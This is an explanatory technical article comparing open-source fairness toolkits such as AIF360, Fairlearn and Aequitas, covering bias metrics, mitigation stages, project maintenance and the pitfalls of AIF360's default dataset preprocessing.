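# Open-source fairness toolkits: how AIF360 and similar libraries standardise bias metrics and datasets

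## What a fairness toolkit is and what it asks its user to declare

A fairness toolkit is a free software library for checking whether a model treats groups of people differently. A model here is a program that has learned from past records to sort new cases, usually into yes or no. The user loads records about people, and the toolkit computes how much outcomes or errors differ between groups. Many toolkits can also change the data, the model or its predictions to reduce the difference. Banks, employers, courts and health systems use models to help decide who gets a loan, a job, bail or treatment, and toolkits give the people who build or review those models ready-made tests.

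The best-known example is AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), which IBM published in 2018. Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *AI Fairness 360*, counted 71 metrics and nine correction procedures in the first release. They define a metric as a number that measures unwanted bias, and unwanted bias as a systematic error that favours one group over another.

An example shows what such a library needs before it can compute anything. Suppose a health insurer runs a care management programme, which gives extra care to patients with complex medical needs. The programme has fewer places than patients who might benefit, so the insurer trains a model on past records and offers places to the patients the model flags. AIF360's *Medical Expenditure Tutorial* works through this case with data from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS), a US government household survey of health care use and spending.

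### Three declarations

A table of patients has columns for age, race, diagnoses and visits. The user has to declare which column matters for fairness, which group might be disadvantaged, and whether being flagged is good or bad for a patient, because the table doesn't include this information.

The protected attribute is the characteristic that divides people into groups for comparison. In the care case, the insurer could examine race, sex or age, and might find a different result for each among the same patients. Bellamy and colleagues give race, gender, caste and religion as examples and say that the right attribute depends on the application.

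The privileged value of the protected attribute marks the group considered historically advantaged. People with any other value usually fall into the unprivileged group. Which group is privileged depends on the setting. In AIF360's own examples, men are the privileged group in the income dataset and women are in the reoffending dataset.

The favourable label is the outcome value that counts as an advantage to the person, such as receiving a loan or not being arrested. It is the easiest of the three to get wrong. A "high risk" rating can bring a harsher penalty in a criminal court, but it brings help in the care programme. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, notes that US federal courts use one risk score to direct risk-reduction efforts, so a high rating may count as a benefit even within criminal justice. If 10% of Black patients and 20% of white patients get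 a place, the gap is −10 percentage points when a place is the favourable label. If the user declares "no place" favourable by mistake, AIF360 will compute a gap of +10 points, an apparent advantage for Black patients.

AIF360 fills in all three declarations in advance for MEPS. The label column is UTILIZATION, the favourable value is 1, the protected attribute is RACE and the privileged value is White.

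The favourable label has to be based on something that was recorded, so the user must also choose which record to use. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for extra help by predicting their health care costs. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, because unequal access to care meant that less money was spent on treating them. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those getting help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The study covered one algorithm at one medical centre, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere, but the mechanism is general. A toolkit given a column of costs or past visits measures fairness against that column and has no other information about illness.

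### Rates, errors and two ideas of fairness

Once the user has made these declarations, a toolkit can start counting. Suppose the insurer scored 1,000 white and 1,000 Black patients, then waited a year to see who needed a lot of care. These figures are invented.

| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and used a lot of care (true positives) | 120 | 60 |
| Flagged, but used little care (false positives) | 80 | 40 |
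| Not flagged, but used a lot of care (false negatives) | 80 | 40 |
| Not flagged, and used little care (true negatives) | 720 | 860 |

These four counts make up the confusion matrix, which sorts cases by predicted and actual outcome. The base rate is the share of a group that has the favourable label in the data, here 20% of white patients (200 of 1,000) and 10% of Black patients (100 of 1,000). The selection rate is the share of a group to which the model gives the favourable label, and in this example it happens to equal the base rate for both groups. A toolkit can compute base rates from the records alone, before any model exists, but to compute error rates it must compare the recorded labels with a model's predictions.

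Whether this model is fair depends on which numbers one compares. It flags white patients twice as often as Black patients. In each group, though, it flags 60% of the heavy users of care, and 60% of the patients it flags turn out to be heavy users. Among patients who used little care, it flags 10% of the white ones and only 4.4% of the Black ones. *Fairness Definitions Explained* (Verma and Rubin, 2018) applied twenty published definitions to a single case study and likewise found that some were met and others were not.

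All of these comparisons concern group fairness, the goal that groups should receive similar treatment or outcomes on average. Individual fairness is the goal that similar people should receive similar treatment, whatever their group. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) defines this formally, using a task-specific distance between every two people. A model is fair if the difference between any two people's chances of each outcome is no larger than the distance between them. For example, two equally ill patients are at distance zero, so they must have the same chance of a place.

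A decision can satisfy group fairness but not individual fairness. An insurer could equalise selection rates by giving places to the sickest white patients and the healthiest Black ones, and a group metric built on selection rates would show no gap. Individual fairness rules that out, but only if somebody can supply the distances between people, which Dwork and colleagues counted among the most challenging parts of their framework. They imagined a regulator or a civil rights organisation setting them in public. Toolkits use a simpler measure. The consistency score described in *Themis-ml* (Bantilan, 2017) compares each person's label with the labels of their nearest neighbours in the data, so whoever picks the columns decides who counts as similar.

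### Where a correction can act

If the insurer finds a gap it wants to reduce, it can intervene at three points. Bellamy and colleagues group AIF360's mitigation algorithms, which reduce measured gaps, by these points.

Pre-processing changes the training data. Reweighing, for instance, gives more weight during training to Black patients with high use and white patients with low use, and less to the others. The main limit, Bantilan notes, is that some kinds of model cannot be trained on weighted data.

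In-processing changes how a model learns, often by adding a penalty when predictions depend on race. Adebayo and Kagal (2016), in *Iterative Orthogonal Feature Projection for Diagnosing Bias in Black-Box Models*, observed that such techniques typically work for only one type of model.

Post-processing leaves the model alone and changes its predictions. One such method, reject option classification, applies to the patients closest to the cut-off, where the model is least certain. It gives places to those in the unprivileged group and withholds them from those in the privileged group. The insurer must then know each patient's race when it decides, but it may lack that information or be barred from using it.

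A user's access to the data and model often determines which bias mitigation methods are available. An insurer that bought a finished score from a vendor cannot change the training data or the learning algorithm, so it can only use post-processing.

### Why toolkits appeared

By early 2018 researchers had proposed so many mathematical definitions of fairness that Narayanan (2018) devoted a conference tutorial to them, *21 fairness definitions and their politics*. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) described the field's terminology and notation as "wildly inconsistent". Narayanan argued that the number of definitions should be welcomed, since each carries its own values and no technical argument can pick the right one. Nobody defended the inconsistent naming, and software could help reduce it.

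A public dispute in which both sides had their arithmetic right had meanwhile shown that the choice of definition has consequences. It concerned COMPAS, a score made by the company Northpointe that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and followed the defendants for two years. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, the score had marked 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had marked 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the charge of racial bias on the grounds that a higher-risk rating meant about the same for both groups. ProPublica's own figures support this fairly well, since 63% of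 Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with such a rating went on to reoffend.

Other researchers defended COMPAS on the related ground of calibration. A score is calibrated within groups if, for example, about 30% of the people in each group who receive a 30% risk turn out to have the outcome. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that no score can be calibrated within groups and also have equal averages for the two groups' positive cases and equal averages for their negative cases, unless the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. Even coming close to all three conditions requires data close to one of these two exceptions.

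Chouldechova derived a sister result for yes-or-no ratings, and it explains the invented care figures. Write p for a group's base rate, PPV for the share of flagged people who have the outcome, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

In the care case, PPV is 60% and FNR is 40% for both groups, so their false positive rates can differ only because of the base rate, p. Base rates of 20% and 10% give false positive rates of 10% and 4.4%. Better engineering could not close that gap while PPV and FNR stay equal across the groups. In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a score whose ratings meant the same for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

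Anyone auditing a model therefore needed to compute several metrics side by side, but existing software covered only parts of the job. *FairTest* (Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2015) presents a debugging tool that searches for subgroups in which a model's outputs are strongly associated with a protected attribute. The tool showed, for example, that a model predicting hospital visits made its errors mostly on elderly patients, but it did not offer remedies. FairML, the project behind Adebayo and Kagal's method, ranks how heavily a model depends on each input. Themis-ml offered corrections at all three points, but it assumed exactly two groups, and Bantilan left out data loading because it varies so much between applications. Fairness Comparison, the software that accompanied *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues,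 2018), served mainly as a test bed for ranking algorithms on equal terms.

Bellamy and colleagues set out to unify these efforts. IBM Research's *Introducing AI Fairness 360* describes the toolkit as a summer project and stresses its focus on mitigation and on use in industry. It also highlights the example of predicting medical expenditure, which IBM had done for health insurers for years without explicitly considering fairness.

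### What a toolkit standardises

When people call a toolkit a standard, they may have any of three things in mind, and these deserve different amounts of trust.

A fairness toolkit standardises the definition of each metric. Chouldechova notes that statistical parity, the requirement of equal selection rates, is also called "equal acceptance rates" and "group fairness", and that writers do not always use these terms as synonyms. A library function has one definition, which anyone can read in the code, but definitions can still differ between libraries. AIF360 subtracts the privileged group's selection rate from the unprivileged group's, and Themis-ml does the reverse, so the same disadvantage is a negative number in AIF360 and a positive number in Themis-ml.

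AIF360 also standardises the format and preparation of data. It puts every dataset into an object that holds the features, the labels, the protected attributes and their names, and its first release included loaders for seven well-known datasets. Friedler and colleagues found that fairness algorithms are sensitive to preprocessing and to which records are in the training set, so two studies that clean the same file differently may not be comparable. Shared preparation reduces this problem, but it also determines which groups are compared. For the COMPAS data, AIF360 compares Caucasian defendants with everyone else as a single group, while Chouldechova kept only the 6,150 African-American and Caucasian defendants. Both choices are defensible, but the resulting metrics measure different things.

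The last is the interface for corrections. In AIF360, every mitigation algorithm takes a dataset object and returns a new one. All of them use `fit` to learn a correction and `transform` or `predict` to apply it, so a user can replace one algorithm with another by editing a line or two and then run the same metrics again. This is the least contentious of the three, since it standardises how people call a method without settling whether they should use it.

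IBM's first mock-ups of the AIF360 web demonstration asked visitors to choose a dataset, one or two protected attributes and a metric. Bellamy and colleagues report that even visitors who knew AI found this overwhelming, because they were not yet equipped to make those choices. The designers reduced the first step to choosing one of three datasets, and displayed five metrics for each with the protected attributes already selected.

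## Choosing between AIF360, Fairlearn, Aequitas and other toolkits

The web demonstration shows only a small part of AIF360. An auditor who installs the library, for instance to check the care programme model, works with four kinds of Python object. Other toolkits divide the work differently, which affects which groups an auditor can compare, which corrections are available and how easily someone else can retrace the analysis.

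### How data moves through AIF360

Bellamy and colleagues divided AIF360 into datasets, metrics, explainers and algorithms. There are several types of dataset, and the type determines which metrics and algorithms can be used. The main group metrics require a `BinaryLabelDataset`, in which each person has one label, either favourable or unfavourable. Users therefore have to convert an outcome such as dollars spent on care into one of those two values before applying these metrics.

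A metric object computes base rates from one dataset. To compute error rates, it also needs a second dataset with the model's predictions for the same people. For the invented care figures, the equal opportunity difference (the gap in true positive rates) is 0, because the model flags 60% of heavy users in each group. The average odds difference, which averages that gap with the gap in false positive rates, is about −2.8 points. Another metric class measures how much a correction has changed each person's record.

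An explainer object describes a metric in words. In the first release, it did little more than print the metric's value with its definition and ideal value. Bellamy and colleagues also described a more ambitious explainer that would show which group a gap comes from. In a German credit dataset, for example, it would trace the disadvantage of younger applicants to those aged 17 to 27.

Algorithm objects carry out the corrections. If the insurer tries reweighing, the work goes as follows:

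1. The auditor loads the records into a dataset object and splits it into training, validation and test sets.
2. Reweighing takes the training set and returns a copy with new weights.
3. A model learns from the reweighted copy.
4. The model's predictions for the test patients go into another dataset, with the same people and features as the test set but new labels.
5. If the insurer also wants post-processing, a second algorithm learns its settings from the validation set, then takes the predictions and returns a corrected version.

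AIF360 stores recorded outcomes and predictions in the same format, so an auditor can compute selection rates or base rates at each stage and see where a gap changed. Each new object also stores a link to the version it came from and details of the algorithm that changed it, so a reviewer who receives the final object can trace the corrections back. This record starts when the data enters AIF360, so it omits earlier changes, such as the deletion of incomplete records from a spreadsheet.

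This design suits people who want to compare many mitigation methods. AIF360's own description, reproduced by the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, lists 15, up from nine at launch. However, users must move their data into AIF360's own objects, whereas most Python users keep data in ordinary tables and train models with scikit-learn, a general machine learning library.

In 2020 AIF360 gained a second interface that follows scikit-learn's conventions (LF AI, 2020). It keeps features and outcomes in separate tables, with each person's protected attributes in the row labels. Metrics are functions that take the recorded outcomes, the predictions and the name of the protected attribute. This fits more easily into existing code, but ordinary tables do not keep AIF360's record of a dataset's earlier versions. Features were also moved to the new interface in stages. The release notes for AIF360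 (2022) list MEPS and reject option classification among the parts newly moved, so a user who follows an older tutorial may not find every step in the newer style.

### Fairlearn and comparisons among many groups

Fairlearn began as a project at Microsoft Research in New York. Its central tool, `MetricFrame`, works on plain columns, and the library has no dataset object. The user supplies a metric, the recorded outcomes, the predictions and one or more "sensitive features", Fairlearn's term for protected attributes. `MetricFrame` returns the metric for each group. If the user supplies both race and sex, it returns a row for every combination of the two.

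A table with one row per group doesn't require anyone to name a privileged group, which matters for the care programme. AIF360's ready-made MEPS data compares White people with everyone else. If the model flags 12% of everyone else, that figure could combine 6% for one group and 18% for another of the same size. The table would show this difference, which a single pooled gap would hide.

AIF360 can also compare several groups, but this takes more work. The user can run a metric repeatedly with different groups, and the 2022 release added helpers that compare each group with the rest or measure intersections of several attributes. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / Trusted-AI/AIF360 issues and pull requests* shows that a proposal to add bias corrections for intersecting groups was still open in late 2024. Fairlearn's *Frequently asked questions* states that all of its mitigation techniques support several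 attributes and attributes with more than two values.

Fairlearn's best-known bias corrections, exponentiated gradient and grid search, act during training. The user chooses a constraint, such as a limit on the gap in selection rates, and the algorithm repeatedly trains an ordinary model on reweighted data until the predictions roughly satisfy it. This works with any model that has scikit-learn's `fit` and `predict` methods. AIF360 also offers both algorithms, so they are not a reason to prefer Fairlearn.

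The Fairlearn project has no concrete plans to add bias detection for datasets, whereas AIF360 has metrics for recorded data before any model exists. Fairlearn users can work around this by passing the recorded outcomes in place of predictions, which gives each group's base rate. Fairlearn also has no automated tool for recommending a correction. Its documentation covers allocation harms, where a system withholds something, such as a place in a care programme, and quality-of-service harms, where a system works less well for some people.

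### Aequitas and the fairness tree

Aequitas, which researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2018, began as an auditing tool. The user gives it a table of predictions, outcomes and attributes, and it compares each group's rates with those of a reference group. Bellamy and colleagues noted that it served policy makers as well as data scientists, through a website where people could upload data.

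Aequitas's most distinctive feature is the "fairness tree", a chart of questions that leads to a metric. One early question is whether the user cares about who gets selected or who suffers from errors. If errors matter, the next question is whether the decision punishes people or helps them. The tree leads towards metrics based on false positives for punitive decisions, which do most harm to people the model wrongly flags, and towards metrics based on false negatives for helpful ones, which do most harm to people it misses.

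In the care programme example, these answers determine whether the invented model looks equal. It looks unequal if the insurer chooses selection rates, but equal if the insurer chooses errors and says that a place is a form of help. This is because the model misses the same share of heavy users in both groups. The tree makes the choice explicit, which is better than accepting whichever metric a tutorial uses, but it doesn't determine which answer is right.

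Aequitas Flow later extended the library beyond auditing to whole experiments, in which a user trains models with several bias corrections, tunes them and compares the results. It shares many features with AIF360, and auditing and correction libraries are now less distinct than they were in 2018.

### Smaller and more specialised tools

Google's What-If Tool lets users explore a model with little code. They can edit one person's record and see how the prediction changes, or move the cut-off for a group and see the effect on error rates. Fairness Indicators, also from Google, is part of TensorFlow Model Analysis, a library for evaluating TensorFlow models. It computes metrics for subsets of the data and can monitor a model over time. It best suits teams that already use TensorFlow.

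LinkedIn's LiFT uses Spark to measure gaps between groups in datasets too large for one computer. OxonFair, from researchers at Oxford, corrects yes-or-no classifiers by setting cut-offs on held-out data, and works with models that take text, images or tables.

| Toolkit | Groups | Stages of correction | Datasets shipped | Licence | Latest release | Maintained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIF360 | Privileged against unprivileged; other comparisons through helpers | Before, during and after training | Seven at launch, including Adult income, German credit, COMPAS and MEPS | Apache 2.0 | 0.6.1, April 2024 | Barely |
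| Fairlearn | Any number | Before, during and after training | Adult income, ACSIncome, Boston housing, Diabetes 130-Hospitals | MIT | 0.14.0, June 2026 | Yes |
| Aequitas | Any number, against a reference group | All three through Aequitas Flow | Bank account fraud and US census data through Aequitas Flow | Barred commercial use in 2018 | 1.1.0, February 2026 | Yes |
| Fairness Indicators | Any number of slices | None | None | Apache 2.0 | 0.52.0, June 2026 | Yes |
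| What-If Tool | Slices by one or two columns | Group cut-offs, for exploration | None | Apache 2.0 | 1.8.1, October 2021 | No |

A company that wants to use Aequitas should read the licence file in the current release, since terms can change between versions.

### Who still maintains the code

Most open-source fairness toolkits are not actively maintained. *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (Mim, Zohra and colleagues, 2025) found 62 such tools on GitHub, of which 32% were active as of 2024, meaning that someone had committed a change to the code within the past year. All the active tools used Python or R, which excludes LiFT, written in Scala.

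*Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (Mim, 2025) describes an earlier taxonomy that sorted 14 toolkits by the stage at which they act. A search using keywords from those projects found 48 more, and 20 of the resulting 62 were active. A companion study, *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (Mim, Vares and colleagues, 2025), found that 53% of fairness projects became inactive within three years. Projects with industry or other non-academic backing were maintained most consistently.

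AIF360 had such backing, but its development has slowed a great deal. LF AI, part of the Linux Foundation, took the project over from IBM in July 2020, offering neutral governance and hoping to attract more contributors. The release history in piwheels' *aif360* lists four releases since then, in March 2021, September 2022, February 2024 and April 2024. In October 2026, the April 2024 version was still the latest on PyPI, the index from which Python users install packages.

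Repository figures from 2025 show the same decline. Ecosyste.ms' *aif360* lists two commits and one merged contribution in the preceding year, against 210 open issues. Samuel Hoffman, one of the original developers, had made 160 of the project's 358 commits. Good First Issue's *Trusted-AI/AIF360* gives 13 November 2025 as the date of the last recorded change. The foundation, now called LF AI & Data, includes a "substantial and ongoing flow of commits" among its criteria for projects, which two commits in a year hardly meet.

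Mim nevertheless describes AIF360 as actively maintained, with a robust community. Both accounts can be true because a test of one commit per year is easy to pass, and because people still use the library heavily, with about 21,600 downloads in a month in the same 2025 figures. An auditor can therefore expect others to recognise the tool, but cannot assume that anyone will fix a bug.

Fairlearn has published four releases since AIF360's last one, according to piwheels' *fairlearn*, and Fairlearn's *Installation and version guide* already has an entry for version 0.15.0. Much of this work is routine maintenance rather than new fairness methods. Fairlearn's *v0.14.0*, for example, lists support for Python 3.13 and a newer version of SciPy, a scientific computing library Fairlearn relies on. Without such updates, a library gradually stops installing.

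For a single audit, old code can be an advantage, because the formula for a selection rate doesn't change and a frozen library will give the same answer next year. The difficulty is with dependencies. AIF360 needs specific versions of many other packages, and its documentation lists Python 3.8 to 3.11 as supported and strongly recommends installing the library in an isolated environment. The metrics work without the optional packages, so an auditor who only wants to measure gaps will have fewer problems than one who needs a correction that depends on TensorFlow.

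### What the toolkits leave unmeasured

A model can do well in a toolkit's audit and still be a poor choice for deployment. In *RISED*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) built a set of tests for models that support high-stakes decisions and compared its coverage with that of Fairlearn 0.13. They generated 10,000 synthetic patients, trained a model on 8,000 of them to predict an adverse clinical event, and tested it on the rest. The model ranked patients very well, with an AUC of 0.96. AUC measures how reliably a model scores people who have the outcome above people who do not; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

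Fairlearn gave a demographic parity difference of 0.086, meaning that the highest and lowest selection rates among the groups were 8.6 points apart. The equalized odds difference, which reports the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates, was 0.113. Further tests in RISED examined matters that those numbers do not touch:

- **Small changes in the input.** Random noise, standing in for differences in measurement between sites, changed the decision for up to 10.1% of patients.
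- **The cut-off.** Moving the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.1 changed the decision for 19.9% of patients.
- **Need.** The model's scores had a correlation of 0.73 with need when the recorded outcome stood for need, and 0.60 when an index of other illnesses did. The pass mark was 0.70, so the verdict depended on the stand-in.

The last test is the most relevant to the care programme. A health system could equalise every rate in AIF360 and still repeat the error of the commercial algorithm that used costs to measure illness. RISED does not solve this problem either. Bellibatlu and colleagues report the result as a diagnosis, with no pass or fail, until someone supplies a measure of need that is independent of the outcome.

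Some of the other contrasts are weaker than they look. The synthetic outcome came from the patients' own features, which helps to explain the very high AUC. Moving the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.1 is also a far larger change than a clinic would normally make, and a 5-point move changed only about 2% of decisions. But results were worse on the real records in the Diabetes 130-Hospitals data, which Fairlearn also includes. There, the largest shift changed 49.1% of decisions, and the AUC differed by 0.26 between the best-served and worst-served subgroups.

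The comparison also understates what Fairlearn can do. Its coverage table lists confidence intervals and a pass/fail rule based on them only for RISED. Fairlearn lacks the rule, but its *v0.10.0* notes, from 2023, list bootstrapping as an addition to `MetricFrame`. Bootstrapping estimates uncertainty by recomputing a metric on many random resamples of the data. The table also leaves calibration blank for Fairlearn, but users can measure calibration by group by writing a suitable function and passing it to `MetricFrame`.

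RISED's AUC gap on the synthetic patients was larger than Fairlearn's, 0.059 against 0.031, because the two figures compare different groups. Fairlearn's figure covers only race, while RISED's covers race, sex, age and insurance together. The RISED gap is between patients aged 75 or over and patients whose race is "Other". Those two groups can overlap, and the second had only about 82 people in the test set.

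The toolkits also omit issues that no test of a finished model can cover. Bellamy and colleagues acknowledge that AIF360's metrics concern who receives benefits and do not cover compensation for people harmed by a system. The Fairlearn project advises users to keep checking a model after deployment, because it may cause harms they did not expect and people may change how they use it.

### Text and language models

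Most of these libraries assume that the data is a table of people with a yes-or-no outcome for each. Mim's survey of 62 projects found that fairness tools mainly target traditional classification, although some now address large language models.

How well the existing metrics apply to a language model depends on its task. If the insurer asks one to read each patient's notes and answer whether the patient should get a place, the answers are predictions, and the auditor can compare selection rates and errors by race as before. The Fairlearn project says its metrics apply to any classifier, whatever the input, though it has not yet studied text or images. Correcting the model is harder, because Fairlearn's mitigation algorithms need a model they can train through `fit` and `predict`, and a language model rented from a provider may not allow this.

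If the model writes free text, there is usually no favourable label to count. According to Oracle's *Release Notes*, version 1.3.0 of its Guardian AI library, from March 2025, instead measures whether a language model is more toxic when it talks about one group of people than another. Like the statistical parity difference, this compares an average outcome between groups, but the groups are the people the text is about, who may have no connection with the user. Any bias in judging whether each text is toxic will also affect the result. Error-based metrics such as the equal opportunity difference have no direct counterpart, because there is no recorded correct answer for each text.

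Mim and colleagues' list of 62 tools includes LangTest, from John Snow Labs, as a tool for testing models for bias. Its bias tests replace a name or pronoun in the input with one associated with another group and check whether the output changes. This is closer to individual fairness than to a comparison of group averages. A low toxicity gap and a high pass rate on these tests would both be useful to know, but neither would predict the model's selection rates if the insurer used it to allocate places.

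### Questions that decide the choice

The choice of toolkit depends partly on how many groups the audit needs to compare. Fairlearn and Aequitas are better suited to an insurer that must report on every racial group separately. AIF360 works well for one clear comparison, such as between women and men. More groups also mean fewer people in each, so an auditor who splits the data finely should report confidence intervals.

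The choice of toolkit depends partly on which stage the user can change. A team that controls its training data can use AIF360's reweighing, and a team that trains its own model can use constrained training in either AIF360 or Fairlearn. A hospital that buys a finished score can only use post-processing. Someone who only reports on a model may need no correction, in which case Aequitas or Fairlearn's `MetricFrame` is enough. For research that compares many published corrections on the same data, AIF360 still has the broadest collection.

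Fairlearn is the safer choice for a check that has to run every month for years, because its maintainers keep it compatible with current software. AIF360's slow maintenance matters less for a one-off audit, as long as the auditor records the exact version of every package. An auditor can also use both, correcting predictions with AIF360 and then measuring them with Fairlearn, which needs only columns of true labels, predictions and group membership. A combined audit should run on Python 3.11, the oldest version Fairlearn supports and the newest AIF360 supports.

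## Loading a dataset with the standard preprocessing steps

AIF360's `StandardDataset` class turns a table of records into a dataset object with only numeric columns. Bellamy and colleagues explain that raw data usually needs cleaning, and that researchers often run several experiments on different columns of the same file. The class is loosely based on code from Fairness Comparison, Friedler and colleagues' test bed.

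An auditor can apply the class to a company's own records or use one of the loaders IBM built on it. Each loader presets the three declarations, as AIF360's *Base Class* documentation shows for the first four datasets below.

| Dataset | Records | Favourable label | Privileged group by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 people in a 1994 US survey | Income above $50,000 | White; male |
| German Credit | 1,000 loans from 1973–75 | Good credit | Male; aged 25 or over |
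| COMPAS | 7,214 Florida defendants, before filtering | No reoffending within two years | Caucasian; female |
| Bank Marketing | Sales calls by a Portuguese bank | Customer took out a deposit | Aged 25 or over |
| MEPS (three files) | People in a US household survey | High use of health care | White |

Some of these defaults are debatable. For instance, it isn't obvious that buying a savings product after a sales call is an advantage to the customer. Users can replace any default when they call the loader, but they have to notice it first.

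### Dataset-specific code

After reading the file, the loader can run a preprocessing function written for that dataset, which the user sets through the `custom_preprocessing` argument. Adult and Bank Marketing have no such function. The COMPAS function applies the same filters as ProPublica's analysis, dropping defendants who were screened more than 30 days before or after their arrest, or who had no matching case, no score or only a minor traffic charge.

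A user can pass a different preprocessing function, but it replaces the default one. Someone who adds a small step to the COMPAS loader therefore loses ProPublica's filters unless they copy them into the new function.

### Dropping columns

The routine then removes columns. `features_to_keep` lists the ones to retain, and `features_to_drop` overrides it. If the user gives neither list, every column stays.

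The default lists leave out some important information. The COMPAS loader keeps eleven columns but omits the COMPAS score, which ProPublica and Northpointe argued about. With the default dataset, a user can only train a new model of reoffending. To audit the score itself, the user has to add it to the list.

The Adult loader drops `fnlwgt`, a survey weight that shows roughly how many people each respondent represents. Without it, every respondent counts once, so the metrics describe the people in the file and not the US population. To restore the weight, the user must name the column as the source of weights and remove it from the list of columns to drop.

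Protected attributes stay in the table of features. One example in AIF360's documentation lists sex among the feature names. A model trained on the whole table will therefore use race or sex as an input. An insurer barred from using race would have to remove the race column before training.

### Dropping people with missing values

Next, the routine deletes every row that is missing a value in any remaining column. On Adult, this removes 3,620 rows (7.4%) and leaves 45,222. The only notice is a warning with the number of rows removed.

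The preprocessing drops unneeded columns before it removes rows with missing values, so a missing value in a dropped column does not exclude anyone. One documentation example keeps only age, years of education and sex, and its printed output includes no warning about missing data. Two auditors who start from the same file but choose different model inputs can therefore end up measuring different people.

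The warning doesn't show who the 3,620 people are. Adult marks unknown values with a question mark. In Hugging Face's *adult census income*, a copy of the data, the first record describes a 90-year-old white widow on a low income, with question marks for employer type and occupation. One record proves little, but people with an unknown occupation could easily differ from others in age and income. They are not simply people without work, because Kohavi and Becker (1996) kept only records with more than zero working hours when they extracted the data.

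Dropping incomplete records could change a result in the care programme example. In the invented figures, 100 of 1,000 Black patients used a lot of care. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 have incomplete records and 30 of those are heavy users. Dropping the incomplete records leaves 70 heavy users among 900 patients, so the base rate falls from 10% to 7.8%. If the white patients' records are complete, the gap in base rates grows from −10 to −12.2 percentage points, although no patient's care has changed.

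An auditor can find out whom the default preprocessing removes by loading the Adult dataset twice, once with the default settings and once with `na_values=[]`. The second call treats question marks as ordinary text and keeps all 48,842 people, so the auditor can compare the race, sex and income of the people removed and the people kept. The same setting can also keep everyone in the dataset permanently, because "unknown" becomes a category.

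`StandardDataset` accepts an `na_values` argument, but AIF360's source code never uses it there. Only the ready-made loaders apply it, when they read a file. If an auditor passes a table with question marks directly to `StandardDataset` and sets `na_values=['?']`, the rows with question marks stay in the dataset and no warning appears. The auditor has to convert the question marks to true missing values before passing in the table.

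Dropping incomplete rows is simple and doesn't invent any data. The alternatives also have drawbacks. Filling gaps with typical values makes unusual people look ordinary, and a model can learn from an "unknown" category that is common in one group. The older AIF360 interface has no option to turn this step off. The newer one does, but it still drops rows by default, as AIF360's documentation for `standardize_dataset` shows. An R package that includes the same data, documented in *Adult dataset*, keeps the unknown values because they "might contain some information" and lets the user decide how to handle them.

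### One-hot encoding

Most models require numeric input, so the routine replaces each column of categories with one yes-or-no column per category, a step called one-hot encoding. The column for type of employer becomes `workclass=Private` and a similar column for each other type. Each person has a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the rest.

One-hot encoding keeps every category but loses any order among them. School levels become unrelated columns, so a model no longer has the information that a doctorate comes after a bachelor's degree. The Adult dataset also has a numeric education column that preserves the order, but a company's own data may not have one. Rare categories produce columns that are almost entirely zeros. The user can merge these categories beforehand and choose which columns to encode.

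The protected attribute must stay off the list of columns to encode, because the next step uses its original column. Loading related files together is also safer. The encoding creates columns only for values that occur, so last year's and this year's patient files could end up with different columns if loaded separately. AIF360's Adult loader avoids this by joining the training and test files before encoding.

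### Turning the protected attribute into 1 or 0

If the protected attribute contains text, the routine replaces every privileged value with 1 and every other value with 0. The Adult dataset records five racial categories: White, Black, Asian-Pac-Islander, Amer-Indian-Eskimo and Other. This step merges the last four into one, so neither a metric nor a model can distinguish them afterwards.

The user can also supply a rule instead of a list of values. The German Credit and Bank Marketing loaders use one that returns true for anyone aged 25 or over. The result overwrites the age column, so a model trained on the data cannot distinguish a 26-year-old from a 70-year-old. According to AIF360's documentation, Kamiran and Calders proposed this cut-off in 2009 for German Credit, and the Bank Marketing loader follows the German one.

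If the protected attribute already contains numbers, the routine leaves it unchanged. For example, if a hospital codes race from 1 to 5 and declares 1 privileged, the dataset object keeps all five codes and lists 2, 3, 4 and 5 as unprivileged, so the auditor can still compare any two groups. These separate groups are kept only if the file used numbers rather than words. Code that takes only the first value from the unprivileged list works for a 0/1 column, but here it would compare group 1 with group 2 and omit groups 3, 4 and 5.

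An auditor who wants to keep groups separate can code them as numbers before loading. The newer loaders have a `binary_race` switch that is on by default. For Adult, it merges everyone who is not White into one group. For COMPAS, AIF360's documentation describes it as a filter that keeps only White and Black defendants, whereas the older COMPAS loader merges everyone who is not Caucasian into one group. AIF360 can therefore give different racial gaps for the same data, depending on the loader.

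Changing the privileged group does not change the display names that AIF360 stores for the groups. An auditor who makes men the privileged group in COMPAS should also update the `metadata` argument, or a chart may swap the group labels.

### Turning the label into 1 or 0

The last step does the same for the outcome, giving favourable values 1 and all others 0. This discards finer information, such as the number of visits or dollars. The user can define the favourable values with a list or a rule such as "more than ten visits".

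The loading step treats any label not listed as favourable as unfavourable, which can cause errors without a warning. The Adult loader lists both `>50K` and `>50K.` as favourable because the labels in the test file end with a full stop. Someone who loads the same files and lists only `>50K` will mislabel every high earner in the test file as a low earner.

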